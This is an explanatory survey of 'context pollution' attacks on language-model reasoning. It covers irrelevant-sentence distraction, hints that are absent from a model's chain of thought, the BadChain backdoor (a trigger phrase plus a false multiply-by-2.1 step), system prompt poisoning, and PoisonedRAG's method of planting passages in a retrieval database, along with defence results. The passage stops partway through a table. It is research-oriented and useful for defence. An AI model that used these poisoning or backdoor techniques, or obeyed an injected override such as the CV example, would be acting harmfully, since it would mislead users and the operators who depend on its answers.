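# Context pollution attacks on language-model reasoning

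## What context pollution is, and what was known by the end of 2023

Context pollution is false, misleading or distracting material that makes a language model's reasoning worse when it appears in the text the model reasons from. It may be a wrong step in a worked example, an untrue passage fetched from a database, an irrelevant sentence in an arithmetic problem, or a mistake the model made in an earlier reply and now builds on. An attacker may have put it there, but it can also get there by accident. The model can reach a wrong answer through steps that look fine, so a person who reads them may see little reason to doubt the answer.

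### How a model reasons from its context

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, it uses all the text so far, called the context, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The context consists of the developer's instructions, the question, any examples or documents the software has added, and whatever the model has already written.

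Writing out its working helps a model because the words it writes become part of its context. In chain-of-thought prompting, a technique from 2022, the prompt contains one or more demonstrations, which are worked examples with their intermediate steps. The model then writes similar steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards outputs that score well), to write a long chain of thought before answering. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called a retriever searches a database for the passages most relevant to the question and adds them to the model's context as evidence.

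With all of this in place, the model draws each step c_t of its chain from

p(c_t | question, passages, c_1, …, c_{t−1})

and then draws the answer a from

p(a | question, passages, chain so far).

The formula treats everything to the right of the bar as given, with no separate place for trusted and untrusted text. If a farmer has ten eggs, breaks one and sells the rest at 3 dollars each, a correct chain runs 10 − 1 = 9, then 9 × 3 = 27 dollars. If the first line is changed to 10 − 1 = 8, a model that continues from there may compute 8 × 3 = 24. The multiplication is right and the conclusion follows from it, but the answer is wrong. The question is still in the context and still supports 9, so a model can catch the error, though how often models do so has to be tested by experiment.

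In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C also argues that a model does not distinguish instructions from data, because it only predicts the next token. Developers mark text to show whether it comes from the system, the user or a document, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) points out that these markers are also tokens, which an attacker's text can imitate.

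Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give a mathematical version. A model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding, and the word "the" gets the same vector whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger's web page. Suppose trusted and untrusted text are equally common, and someone tries to tell from a vector which kind of text it came from. The lowest achievable error rate is

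½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 if the distributions never overlap. For bare embeddings TV is below 1, because both kinds of text use the same common words, so some error is certain. Deeper in the network the vectors also carry information about position and surroundings, and there the authors assume an overlap without proving one. None of this stops a model from learning to treat a labelled document with more caution than an instruction. It means that the label is no guarantee. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) takes the same view from the engineering side, where role labels and delimiters are useful practice and fall short of a hard boundary.

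### False content and injected commands

Much of the security literature on this weakness concerns prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in untrusted text. David C's example is a job applicant's CV with a hidden line telling the recruiter's model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate. The polluted egg problem contains a false statement, 10 − 1 = 8, rather than an instruction, and the model goes wrong by using that statement as it would any other.

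This difference affects which defences work. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which describes planting false passages in retrieval databases, cites earlier work in which detectors reliably caught injected instructions. A false passage contains no instruction for such a detector to find. The security standard that Pant and colleagues propose would not help either. It requires a model's refusals, tool permissions and similar decisions to stay the same when someone re-encodes the same content, but it expressly lets those decisions depend on what the content says. A system could therefore meet the standard in full and still give a wrong answer because of false content.

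Usage varies on this point. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies poisoning a RAG database as indirect prompt injection, alongside planting commands.

### Where pollution enters, and what access it takes

An attacker can get the wrong subtraction into the egg problem at four points.

| Entry point | What the attacker needs | In the egg problem | What it reaches |
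|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Power to alter the prompt before it reaches the model | Examples that each take away one item too many | Questions sent with that prompt |
| Retrieval database | Power to add text to a source that feeds the database | A passage reporting that two eggs broke | Any question that fetches the passage |
| Supplied reasoning trace | Control of what the software presents as the model's earlier working | "10 − 1 = 8" as the model's own line | The conversation in hand |
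| Training data or model parameters | Power to add training examples, or to distribute an altered model | A learned habit of subtracting one egg too many on a signal | Every copy of the model |

An attacker can alter a prompt with little access. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which taught models a false step through the worked examples, assumes a dishonest prompt-writing service or someone who intercepts the text between user and model. This attacker never sees the model's parameters or training data. The attacker in Zou and colleagues' study has even less access, and can neither read the database the model draws on nor query the model. Editing a Wikipedia page or putting up a website may be enough if the database collects text from it. NIST calls this kind of access resource control.

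A reasoning trace is all or part of the text of a chain of thought. In some experiments, a model continues a trace that someone else has written or altered. NIST's chart of attacks on generative AI has no class for this. Training data is the hardest route for an attacker, but the scale of modern datasets makes it easier in some cases. When a published dataset is a list of web addresses, an attacker can buy some of the domains and replace their content.

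An attacker who controls a model's training can install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. BadChain achieves the same effect through the prompt, without training.

Experimenters usually report clean accuracy and the attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy when no attack is present, and it matters because an attack that lowers it is easier to notice. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack has its intended effect, but researchers define that effect differently. Zou and colleagues count the questions that receive the attacker's chosen answer. Xiang and colleagues report one rate for responses that include the false step in their working and a stricter one for responses that give the exact target answer, which also requires the model to do the rest of the problem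 correctly. A model that continues from eight eggs but then multiplies incorrectly and answers 26 counts toward the first rate but not the second.

### Pollution without an attacker

The most common source of bad context may be the model itself. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) uses "context pollution" more narrowly, to mean errors, hallucinations and habits of style that pass from a model's earlier replies into its later ones. In one example, a user asked for code built on UMAP, a method for mapping data, and later told the model to use a different method, t-SNE, instead. The model wrote correct code when its earlier reply was left out of the context, but when the reply was included, it carried a UMAP setting into the new code and introduced a bug.

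To see how often this happens, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write 729 replies across 150 real conversations from a public collection, then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check them for pollution. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%) in 59 conversations (39.3%). Most often, GPT-5.2 had kept something from an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else. The next most common problems were reused code and repeated false facts. The researchers checked some of the flagged cases by hand.

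Long contexts are known to degrade model performance whatever they contain, so the researchers also tested whether length caused the flagged replies. They took the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, replaced every earlier model reply with a random encyclopedia passage of the same length, and ran GPT-5.2 again. None of the new replies was flagged. This is good evidence against length as the cause, but the test was easy to pass. It covered only replies already flagged, some of which might not have been flagged on a second attempt even with the original context, and the encyclopedia passages contained little that a model could plausibly carry over.

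In one of the reruns, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies, which it called "unrelated garbage text", though the researchers had inserted that text. This side effect is relevant to supplied reasoning traces.

Earlier replies are useful to the model. Quality fell substantially when Huang and colleagues deleted the whole history, but replacing the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often worked as well as keeping the full text, or better. When arithmetic problems were revealed to the model piece by piece, its accuracy fell, and removing its earlier replies recovered part of the loss. In some failures, a detail the model had invented early on persisted for several turns and led to a wrong answer. Later work on reasoning models uses the term "contextual drag" for a related effect, in which a wrong draft biases new attempts towards similar errors.

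Context pollution can lower a model's score by more than it impairs the model's reasoning. In *Decoupling Logic from Persona*, Nakatsu and Wang (2026) gave two small models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, chat histories in which the assistant had tolerated bad ideas. The larger model's score fell from 0.669 to 0.150, the lowest the scale allowed. Most of this drop occurred because the model stopped producing the structured format that the scoring program read. When they scored the raw text instead, on only two tasks, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.38.

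### One irrelevant sentence

Researchers had known since 2017 that distracting sentences could mislead question-answering systems. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how one such sentence affected step-by-step arithmetic. They picked 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They added one irrelevant sentence to each, varying its topic, the people in it and the size of its numbers. In the egg problem, the added sentence might be "The farmer's neighbour owns four hens." They checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and left the solution unchanged. They tested on a sample of 4,000 of the resulting 58,052 problems.

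The table gives their results for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time. Least-to-most prompting has the model split a problem into smaller questions first. Program prompting has it write Python code for an interpreter to run. Voting means drawing 20 solutions and taking the most common answer.

| Method | Original problems solved (%) | Solved with an irrelevant sentence (%) | Problems solved in every variant (%) |
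|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 6.0 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 18.0 |
| Program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 5.0 |
| "Think step by step", no demonstration | 44.0 | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Chain of thought with voting | 96.0 | 88.1 | 30.0 |
| Least-to-most with voting | 99.0 | 93.4 | 45.0 |

The scores in the last column are very low, but each original problem had about forty variants in the sample, and one wrong answer among them counts as failing the whole problem. The first column slightly overstates the models' accuracy, since the problems were chosen from those that some method could already solve. The drop from 95.0 to 72.4 is more useful.

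The errors took more than one form. In one problem, a woman buys soap at 8 dollars a bar, each bar lasts two months, and the question is how much a year's supply costs. The correct answer is 48 dollars. The added sentence said that her neighbour bought shampoo every ten months. Under least-to-most prompting, the model used the ten in its calculation and answered 960 dollars. Under chain-of-thought prompting, it copied out the problem, including the irrelevant sentence, and didn't use the ten, but it failed to account for how long a bar lasts and multiplied 8 by 12 to get 96 dollars.

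Added sentences lowered accuracy more when they seemed to belong in the problem. With chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was not. Accuracy was also lower when the sentence was about relatives or neighbours of the people in the problem (68.3%) than when it was about strangers (76.6%).

Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and using a demonstration that contained an irrelevant sentence raised it to 76.8%. The right answer was among the 20 sampled solutions for 99.7% of the problems, so the model could still solve nearly all of them, but the extra sentence had made it less likely to produce a good chain of reasoning.

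Early results also suggested that a prompt that works better on clean problems can work worse on polluted ones. Using four demonstrations instead of one raised accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 60.3% to 66.3%. On polluted problems of more than two steps, however, it lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 70.6% when the prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant information. Shi and colleagues suspected overfitting to the demonstrations.

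Both models in that study are long out of date, but *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that irrelevant context still affects later models' arithmetic and choice of reasoning path. Extra context can also help. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a sentence about the language of Russia helped a model complete a sentence about the language of Argentina by making clear what kind of word belonged in the blank.

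### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

A reader can find the error in the egg problem by checking the subtraction. Also in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues reported an influence that the models' written reasoning did not reveal. In their experiment, summarised in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they reordered the options of multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position when it was wrong. Their written reasoning gave detailed arguments for the chosen option and never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

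Later studies used the same method with different hints, such as a user's remark that a professor favours answer A. The experimenter asks the model the same question with and without the hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer and its chain of thought does not mention the hint, the experimenter counts the chain as unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents what produced the answer.

In the formula, the hint is one more item to the right of the bar, and it can shift both the steps and the answer without any step referring to it. How it does so is less clear. *Thought Branches* (2025) sets out several possibilities, from plainly illogical steps that the model would reject without the hint to a slight, unstated bias that builds up over many sentences. Checking each line would expose the illogical steps but might well miss the slow bias, since every line could be defensible on its own.

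Researchers disagree about whether a chain of thought is unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without naming the hint, and Barez and colleagues concede that tests of this kind can overstate the problem. A chain might omit where an idea came from but still record the steps that led to the answer. The dispute matters little for detecting pollution, because either way, someone reading the chain does not learn that the hint was there.

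Reasoning models still show the effect. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, also summarised by Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an answer planted in the prompt about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary questions with nothing planted. It reports unfaithful reasoning at rates of up to 13% in production models, but only 0.37% in DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning switched on. The two studies measure different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the two models' low rates on ordinary questions evidently did not carry over to prompts with a planted answer.

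## BadChain: a false step taught through the prompt's worked examples (2024)

BadChain, an attack that Xiang and colleagues published in January 2024, uses worked examples in the prompt to teach a model to add a false step to its reasoning. The model does this only when the question contains a trigger. It solves the problem as usual, adds the false step at the end, and gives the wrong answer that follows from it. The false step is visible in the written reasoning, whereas the hints in Turpin's experiments changed a model's answer without appearing there.

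### How the attack works

A clean demonstration consists of a question q, a number M of reasoning steps and a correct answer a:

d = [q, x₁, x₂, …, x_M, a]

To poison it, the attacker adds a trigger t to the question, leaves the original steps alone, inserts a false step x* after the last of them, and changes the answer to whatever x* produces:

d̃ = [q + t, x₁, x₂, …, x_M, x*, ã]

The attacker usually alters only some of the demonstrations this way, so that the model can associate the extra step with the trigger. The attacker then adds the same trigger to the victim's question. If the attack works, the model writes its normal solution, then its own version of x*, then the matching wrong answer.

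For arithmetic problems, the false step multiplied the result by 2.1, a factor the researchers picked arbitrarily. In their illustration, a user asks for a forecast of a country's GDP. The model correctly works out 20.8284, multiplies it by 2.1 and reports about 43.74. In the egg problem, the model would reach the correct 27 dollars, then multiply by 2.1 and answer 56.7 dollars. Each calculation is right, but nothing in the problem calls for the last one.

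The false step was different for other tasks. On multiple-choice questions, it changed the answer to the next letter of the alphabet. On true-or-false questions, it reversed the answer, and in a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, it reversed the order of the letters.

The researchers tried two kinds of trigger, a short non-word string of characters and a rare phrase of two to five words. They got the phrase by asking a chatbot for one that would not change the answers to a set of questions. They wanted triggers unrelated to the subject of the question because they thought a model would more easily associate such triggers with the false step. A spelling checker might remove the non-word string but would leave the phrase.

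### The experiment and its results

Xiang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM2 and Meta's Llama2 on six sets of problems. Three were arithmetic: GSM8K, ASDiv and the easier algebra problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The others were CSQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer) and Letter (the last-letter puzzle). They used both ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency, the voting method from the previous section, with ten sampled solutions.

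BadChain sets the number of poisoned demonstrations separately for each model and task. For GSM8K, GPT-4's prompt had four poisoned demonstrations out of eight, while all eight were poisoned in GPT-3.5's prompt with the non-word trigger. An attacker could find a good number using only twenty test questions.

The average attack success rate, measured by how often the model adopted the false step, was 76.6% for Llama2, 85.1% for GPT-3.5, 87.1% for PaLM2 and 97.0% for GPT-4. Accuracy on ordinary problems, without the trigger, often barely changed. With the non-word trigger in its demonstrations, GPT-4 still solved 90.9% of ordinary GSM8K problems, against 91.2% with clean demonstrations. But GPT-3.5 fell from 59.6% to 42.6% on MATH, and Llama2 fell from 49.6% to 30.5% on GSM8K with the phrase trigger. Users might notice losses of that size even if they never saw a trigger.

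### Why the added step matters

An earlier attack also poisoned demonstrations by putting a trigger in the question and changing the answer, but it added no false step. Xiang and colleagues tested it with the original reasoning left in and with no reasoning at all. Neither version succeeded more than 18.3% of the time on any task, and poisoning more of the demonstrations did not help.

The likely reason is that a model bases its answer on the working it has just written, so working that ends in 27 makes 27 a very likely answer. If a demonstration's working ends in 27 but its answer is 56.7, the demonstration doesn't show how to get from one to the other. The model would have to infer the multiplication and then apply it even though its own working ends in 27. BadChain includes the multiplication as a step in the working, so once the model has written "27 × 2.1 = 56.7", it naturally continues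 to the wrong answer.

Xiang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 what the trigger meant. After BadChain's demonstrations, it usually explained that the phrase called for multiplying the result by 2.1. After demonstrations with changed answers but no false step, it replied that the phrase had no significant role, though it pointed out that some of the answers had changed inconsistently. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, as the experiments with hints showed. Comparing results with and without the false step provides much better evidence, because it measures how changing the demonstrations affects the outcome.

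In one of these conversations, however, GPT-4 computed the false answer, 126%, judged that it made no sense in context, and left it out. The request to explain the trigger may have made the model more careful. Still, a model can evidently reject the false step when the result is absurd, but multiplying by 2.1 will often give a figure that is wrong but plausible.

### A false step does not guarantee the intended answer

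On MATH with the non-word trigger and ordinary prompting, GPT-4 added the false step in 82.4% of cases but reached the exact target answer in only 47.1%. Reaching the target also requires solving the problem, which GPT-4 did 71.5% of the time with clean demonstrations. If solving the problem and adding the step were independent, GPT-4 should have reached the target about 59% of the time (0.824 × 0.715), so something else, perhaps the extra multiplication, also reduced its accuracy.

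Llama2 had the same success rate on this task, 82.4%, but produced the target answer only 5.0% of the time. Someone relying on either model would usually get a wrong answer. The lower rate matters to an attacker who wants a particular result, such as a forecast inflated by a set factor.

True-or-false questions cause the opposite problem, because an ordinary mistake also produces the attacker's target answer. Under the older attack with no reasoning steps, GPT-4 gave the target answer to 25.3% of StrategyQA questions, although the attack's recorded success rate was zero. Its error rate on questions without a trigger was about the same, 25.5%.

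### Why majority voting did not help

Voting recovered much of the accuracy lost to Shi and colleagues' irrelevant sentences, but it mostly made BadChain more effective. The attack's success rate was as high or higher with voting in 41 of 48 combinations of model, task and trigger. For GPT-4 on GSM8K with the non-word trigger, voting raised the success rate from 97.0% to 100%, and the share of answers that exactly matched the attacker's target from 89.0% to 95.4%.

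Voting helps when correct solutions reach the same answer and the errors vary. An irrelevant number can lead to many different wrong answers, but BadChain pushes every sample towards the same one. If each of ten independent solutions has an 80% chance of containing the false step, at least six will contain it about 97% of the time. When most samples escape the attack, voting should help the user. Llama2's results on the letter puzzle hint at this, with an attack success rate of 40% for single solutions and 37% after voting.

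### Where the attack breaks down

BadChain is sensitive to the position of the trigger. In the main experiment, the trigger came at the end of the question in both the demonstrations and the victim's query. When Xiang and colleagues moved it in the query but not in the demonstrations, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on GSM8K fell from 97% to 6% with the trigger in the middle and 10% with it at the beginning. The rate also fell sharply on ASDiv and less so on MATH, but stayed above 90% on the three non-arithmetic tasks. Some of those successes were partial, since only 22% of CSQA answers matched the target when the trigger was in the middle.

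A trigger in the middle can work if the demonstrations also put it there. With that change, the success rate on GSM8K was 65.9%. GPT-4 had apparently learned the trigger's position as well as its appearance.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DarkMind*, found two more weaknesses. With a single demonstration, BadChain succeeded only 10% of the time on arithmetic and commonsense questions. With a common word as the trigger, it reached 52% on GPT-4o. The comparison was with their own attack, which needs no demonstrations, so the conditions favoured it. But the results make sense, since one example gives a model little to generalise from, and a common word does little to signal a special rule.

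### Scrambling the demonstrations

Xiang and colleagues proposed two defences meant to break the link between the false step and the wrong answer. Shuffle puts the reasoning steps of each demonstration in random order, while Shuffle++ mixes up all the words across those steps. The table gives the results for GPT-4 with the non-word trigger. Accuracy was measured with clean demonstrations, since a defender who does not know about an attack has to scramble those too.

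| Task | Attack success, undefended (%) | With Shuffle (%) | With Shuffle++ (%) | Accuracy, undefended (%) | With Shuffle (%) | With Shuffle++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0 | 37.7 | 0.4 | 91.2 | 83.6 | 53.5 |
| MATH | 82.4 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 71.5 | 60.6 | 48.6 |
| ASDiv | 95.6 | 37.8 | 0.8 | 91.4 | 84.5 | 55.4 |
| CSQA | 99.6 | 63.4 | 5.3 | 86.2 | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| StrategyQA | 99.1 | 48.7 | 0.7 | 82.8 | 81.1 | 79.0 |
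| Letter | 92.6 | 75.6 | 20.9 | 97.0 | 83.3 | 61.8 |

The researchers concluded that neither defence is good enough. That seems right for arithmetic, since over a quarter of attacks still worked against Shuffle, and Shuffle++ lowered GPT-4's accuracy by between 23 and 38 points. But it looks too harsh for CSQA and StrategyQA, where Shuffle++ nearly eliminated the attack and lowered accuracy by less than four points.

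While developing a defence that retrains the model, Truong and Le (2026), in *Critical-CoT*, reran both defences on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Shuffle++ again stopped nearly all attacks on GSM8K, cutting their success rate from 86.7% to 2.2%, but accuracy fell from 93.9% to 31.6%. On CSQA, where GPT-4 had lost little accuracy, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 88.1% to 46.3%. The scrambled text seems to have actively harmed this newer model's performance. If a model can solve a task without examples, deleting them would be simpler and would also remove the poisoned steps.

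### Who could edit the prompt

BadChain's attacker has to control the demonstrations and also get the trigger into the victim's question. Guo and colleagues argue that these conditions make the attack a largely theoretical threat. Xiang and colleagues suggest two possible attackers, an interceptor and a dishonest prompt-writing service. The interceptor is the less convincing of the two, because someone who can intercept and rewrite a prompt may well be able to rewrite the reply too, which would be easier than teaching the model a false step.

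The trigger makes more sense if the attacker is a dishonest prompt service. A customer who buys a prompt will probably test it, and BadChain's demonstrations would pass because the model answers normally until the trigger appears. The attacker could later put the trigger in a form or document that the customer's software passes to the model. Xiang and colleagues did not test this, however, and the attacker might have little control over where the trigger landed in the question, which could make the attack fail on arithmetic problems.

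BadChain also gives three reasons why nobody would notice the extra line: the user may find the problem too hard to check, the output may go straight into other software, or there may be too many answers to read. These situations do occur, but later work found that readers who look at the reasoning tend to notice the inserted step.

An attacker can also supply the altered text as part of a product. Guo and colleagues put their false rule into the instructions of a customised chatbot, like those in OpenAI's GPT Store. The rule applies when something ordinary, such as a plus sign, appears in the model's reasoning, so the attacker doesn't need to edit the user's question. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) examines attacks hidden in the template that comes with a downloadable model and formats each conversation for the model to read.

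### Poisoned system prompts

A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, sometimes with worked examples. A false example there reaches everyone who uses the application. Li, Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, studied attackers who can change this text but not the users' questions. Such an attacker might break into the application, tamper with a software library it depends on, intercept its traffic, or publish an application that already contains the bad prompt. The attacker needs access similar to BadChain's, but only once. The attack also uses no trigger, so every answer is at risk.

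The first of three methods added an instruction that contradicted the purpose of the original prompt. The second added demonstrations with wrong answers, and the third also included faulty reasoning to support those answers. A second language model wrote the additions, taking about two seconds for a contradictory instruction and around five minutes for examples with reasoning. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems, each sent as a separate request.

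| Model | Clean prompt (%) | Contradictory instruction (%) | Examples with wrong answers (%) | Examples with faulty reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 93.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 89.6 | 25.2 | 39.4 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.4 | 37.4 | 40.6 | 39.2 |

Unlike in BadChain, examples with wrong answers did about as much damage as examples with faulty reasoning. This is probably because BadChain's attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and only when the trigger is present, whereas here any wrong answer lowers accuracy. The added examples also followed a consistent misleading plan that a model could copy.

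Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on and GPT-5-mini mostly stayed below 15% accuracy through conversations of 500 turns. The other two recovered a little as the conversation grew, but remained well below their normal accuracy. Users could do little to prevent this. For Gemini, asking the model to think step by step left accuracy at around 2% against both kinds of poisoned example, and adding correct examples to the question helped only marginally. Repeating the original instructions with each question, a standard defence against prompt injection, also failed.

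Li and colleagues recommend protecting the prompt, for example with a cryptographic signature or checksum that reveals any change. That would catch tampering after the developer had approved the text. It wouldn't help if the developer wrote the poisoned prompt, in which case someone would have to read it to catch the attack. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning*, a survey that groups this attack with BadChain, also consider both attacks vulnerable to careful inspection of the demonstrations.

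### Are stronger models more susceptible?

Xiang and colleagues concluded that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to BadChain, and later papers often repeat the claim. The claim is based on four models from 2023. The table compares each model's average accuracy on clean prompts with its average attack success rate. The last column excludes the letter puzzle. The accuracy figures and the last column are averages calculated from Xiang and colleagues' published results.

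| Model | Average accuracy, no attack (%) | Attack success, six tasks (%) | Attack success without the letter puzzle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 57.9 | 76.6 | 83.7 |
| PaLM2 | 66.4 | 87.1 | 91.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 97.0 | 97.6 |

GPT-4 was clearly the most accurate model and the most susceptible. The other three do not fit the pattern well. PaLM2 was less accurate than GPT-3.5 but slightly more susceptible. Llama2's low average susceptibility comes from the letter puzzle alone. On the other five tasks, it was as susceptible as GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 was far better at solving the problems.

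Tests on newer models gave mixed results. Truong and Le ran BadChain on Llama-2-13B, from 2023, and on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B, both from 2025 and much better at reasoning. The false step appeared at similar rates in all three, in 83.7%, 81.9% and 86.7% of responses respectively. In *Thought Purity*, Xue, Bi and colleagues (2025) found large differences between three models with 8 billion parameters each. The attack's success rate on GSM8K was 83.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, 62.8% for Qwen3-8B and 29.4% for a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate of the three without an attack, but it was also the most susceptible on the other three tasks.

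The DeepSeek model is a version of Llama 3.1 trained on long chains of thought. It was less susceptible than Llama 3.1 on three of the four tasks and slightly more susceptible on the letter puzzle. The two models differ in other training as well, so reasoning may not be the cause. Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning by testing Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning on and off, and they found the opposite pattern. With faulty reasoning in the system prompt, accuracy was 1.8% with reasoning on and 41.0% with it off.

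When a model that normally solves 93% of the problems scores near zero, it seems more likely to be following the examples than to be confused by them. BadChain directly exploits the ability to follow examples. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which small models copied little more than the format of their demonstrations, while larger ones could follow demonstrations that contradicted what they had learned in training. A model could therefore get better at mathematics without becoming easier to attack, as long as it did not also become more likely to follow an odd pattern in its examples. That would explain the flat results in Truong and Le's test and the wide spread among models of equal size, but none of these studies measured example-following separately.

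The choice of measure can also make strong models look more vulnerable. In Guo and colleagues' attack on customised chatbots, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 gave the target answer to the letter puzzle in 99.3% of triggered cases, compared with 15.4% for GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 could solve only 46.4% of these puzzles to begin with, and a model that gets the letters wrong cannot produce the target, which is an altered form of the correct answer. The two models' scores for recognising the trigger were much closer, at 100 for o1 and 81.5 for GPT-3.5.

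Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted BadChain to work through training data, poisoning 5% of the examples. In *MirageBackdoor*, they report average success rates of 0.15% or less on five Qwen and Llama models. These low rates do not show that modern models resist the original attack, because they don't measure the effect of poisoned demonstrations in a prompt.

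## False passages planted in retrieval databases (2024 to 2026)

BadChain and system prompt poisoning require access to the prompt. Someone without that access can publish a false passage and wait for a retrieval-augmented system to fetch it. In the egg problem, a planted false report that two eggs broke can lead the model to a wrong answer even when every reasoning step follows from the evidence, so a reader can find the error only by checking the source.

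### Two conditions for a successful passage

PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues published in February 2024, treats the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks M target questions Q₁, …, Q_M, chooses a false answer Rᵢ for each, and adds a set of passages Γ to the database D. The aim is to maximise the share of target questions that receive the chosen answer:

max over Γ of (1/M) Σᵢ 1[LLM(Qᵢ, Eₖ(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

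Eₖ stands for the k passages that the retriever ranks highest for the question, and LLM stands for the answer the model gives after reading them. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the model gives the chosen answer and 0 otherwise.

An attacker who can't see the database or query the model can't solve this problem directly, so Zou and colleagues replaced it with two conditions that the attacker can work on. The planted passage must be among the k passages that the retriever fetches (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the false answer when that passage is its only evidence (the generation condition). A passage that works alone may still fail alongside genuine ones, but it has a better chance than one that fails alone.

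A planted passage must be retrieved and must also lead the model to the false answer, and it can easily do one without the other. When the researchers planted only the target questions, the retriever fetched them every time, but the model gave the false answer to only 3% of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. When they planted false stories without the questions, the stories made up only about half of the retrieved passages, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, the stories alone were enough, presumably because they already resembled the questions.

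PoisonedRAG builds each planted passage from two pieces of text, P = S ⊕ I. I tells the false story in about 30 words. A language model writes it, and the attacker checks that a model reading it gives the false answer, asking for a new version if not. This took between one and three attempts on average. S makes the retriever fetch the passage. If the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, S is a copy of the question, since no text is more similar to a question than the question itself.

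An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can do more. The retriever turns the question and each passage into vectors, using encoders f_Q and f_T, and ranks passages by how similar the vectors are. The attacker can search for the wording of S that brings the two vectors closest:

S = argmax over S′ of Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I))

The search tends to turn S into a string of disconnected words, and it gained the attacker very little. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions whether or not the attacker knew the retriever. On HotpotQA, the success rate fell from 99% to 94% when the attacker had that knowledge. Zou and colleagues suggest that the garbled words slightly weaken the false passage, and that a plain copy of the question helps the model read what follows as an answer.

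### Five passages among millions

Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three collections. The databases for Natural Questions and HotpotQA held 2.7 million and 5.2 million Wikipedia passages, and the one for MS-MARCO, a set of Bing searches, held 8.8 million passages from the web. They planted five false passages for each question, and the system retrieved five passages per question. Without an attack, PaLM 2 answered between 70% and 83% of the questions correctly. When the attacker did not know the retriever, the attack succeeded on 88% to 99% of questions across eight language models.

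The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the response contained the false answer, so they sometimes overcounted. One planted story was set in an alternate universe where John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. GPT-4 replied that this was true in that universe but that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in ours, and the scoring program recorded a successful attack. When the researchers checked GPT-4's answers to Natural Questions by hand, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

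Five passages were planted among millions, but the model reads only the five that the retriever fetches. In these tests, between 89% and 100% of the fetched passages were planted, so the model often saw no genuine evidence. A separate experiment that varied how many of the five fetched passages were planted is more informative.

| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions, success (%) | HotpotQA, success (%) | MS-MARCO, success (%) |
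|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54 | 44 |
| 2 | 76 | 64 | 65 |
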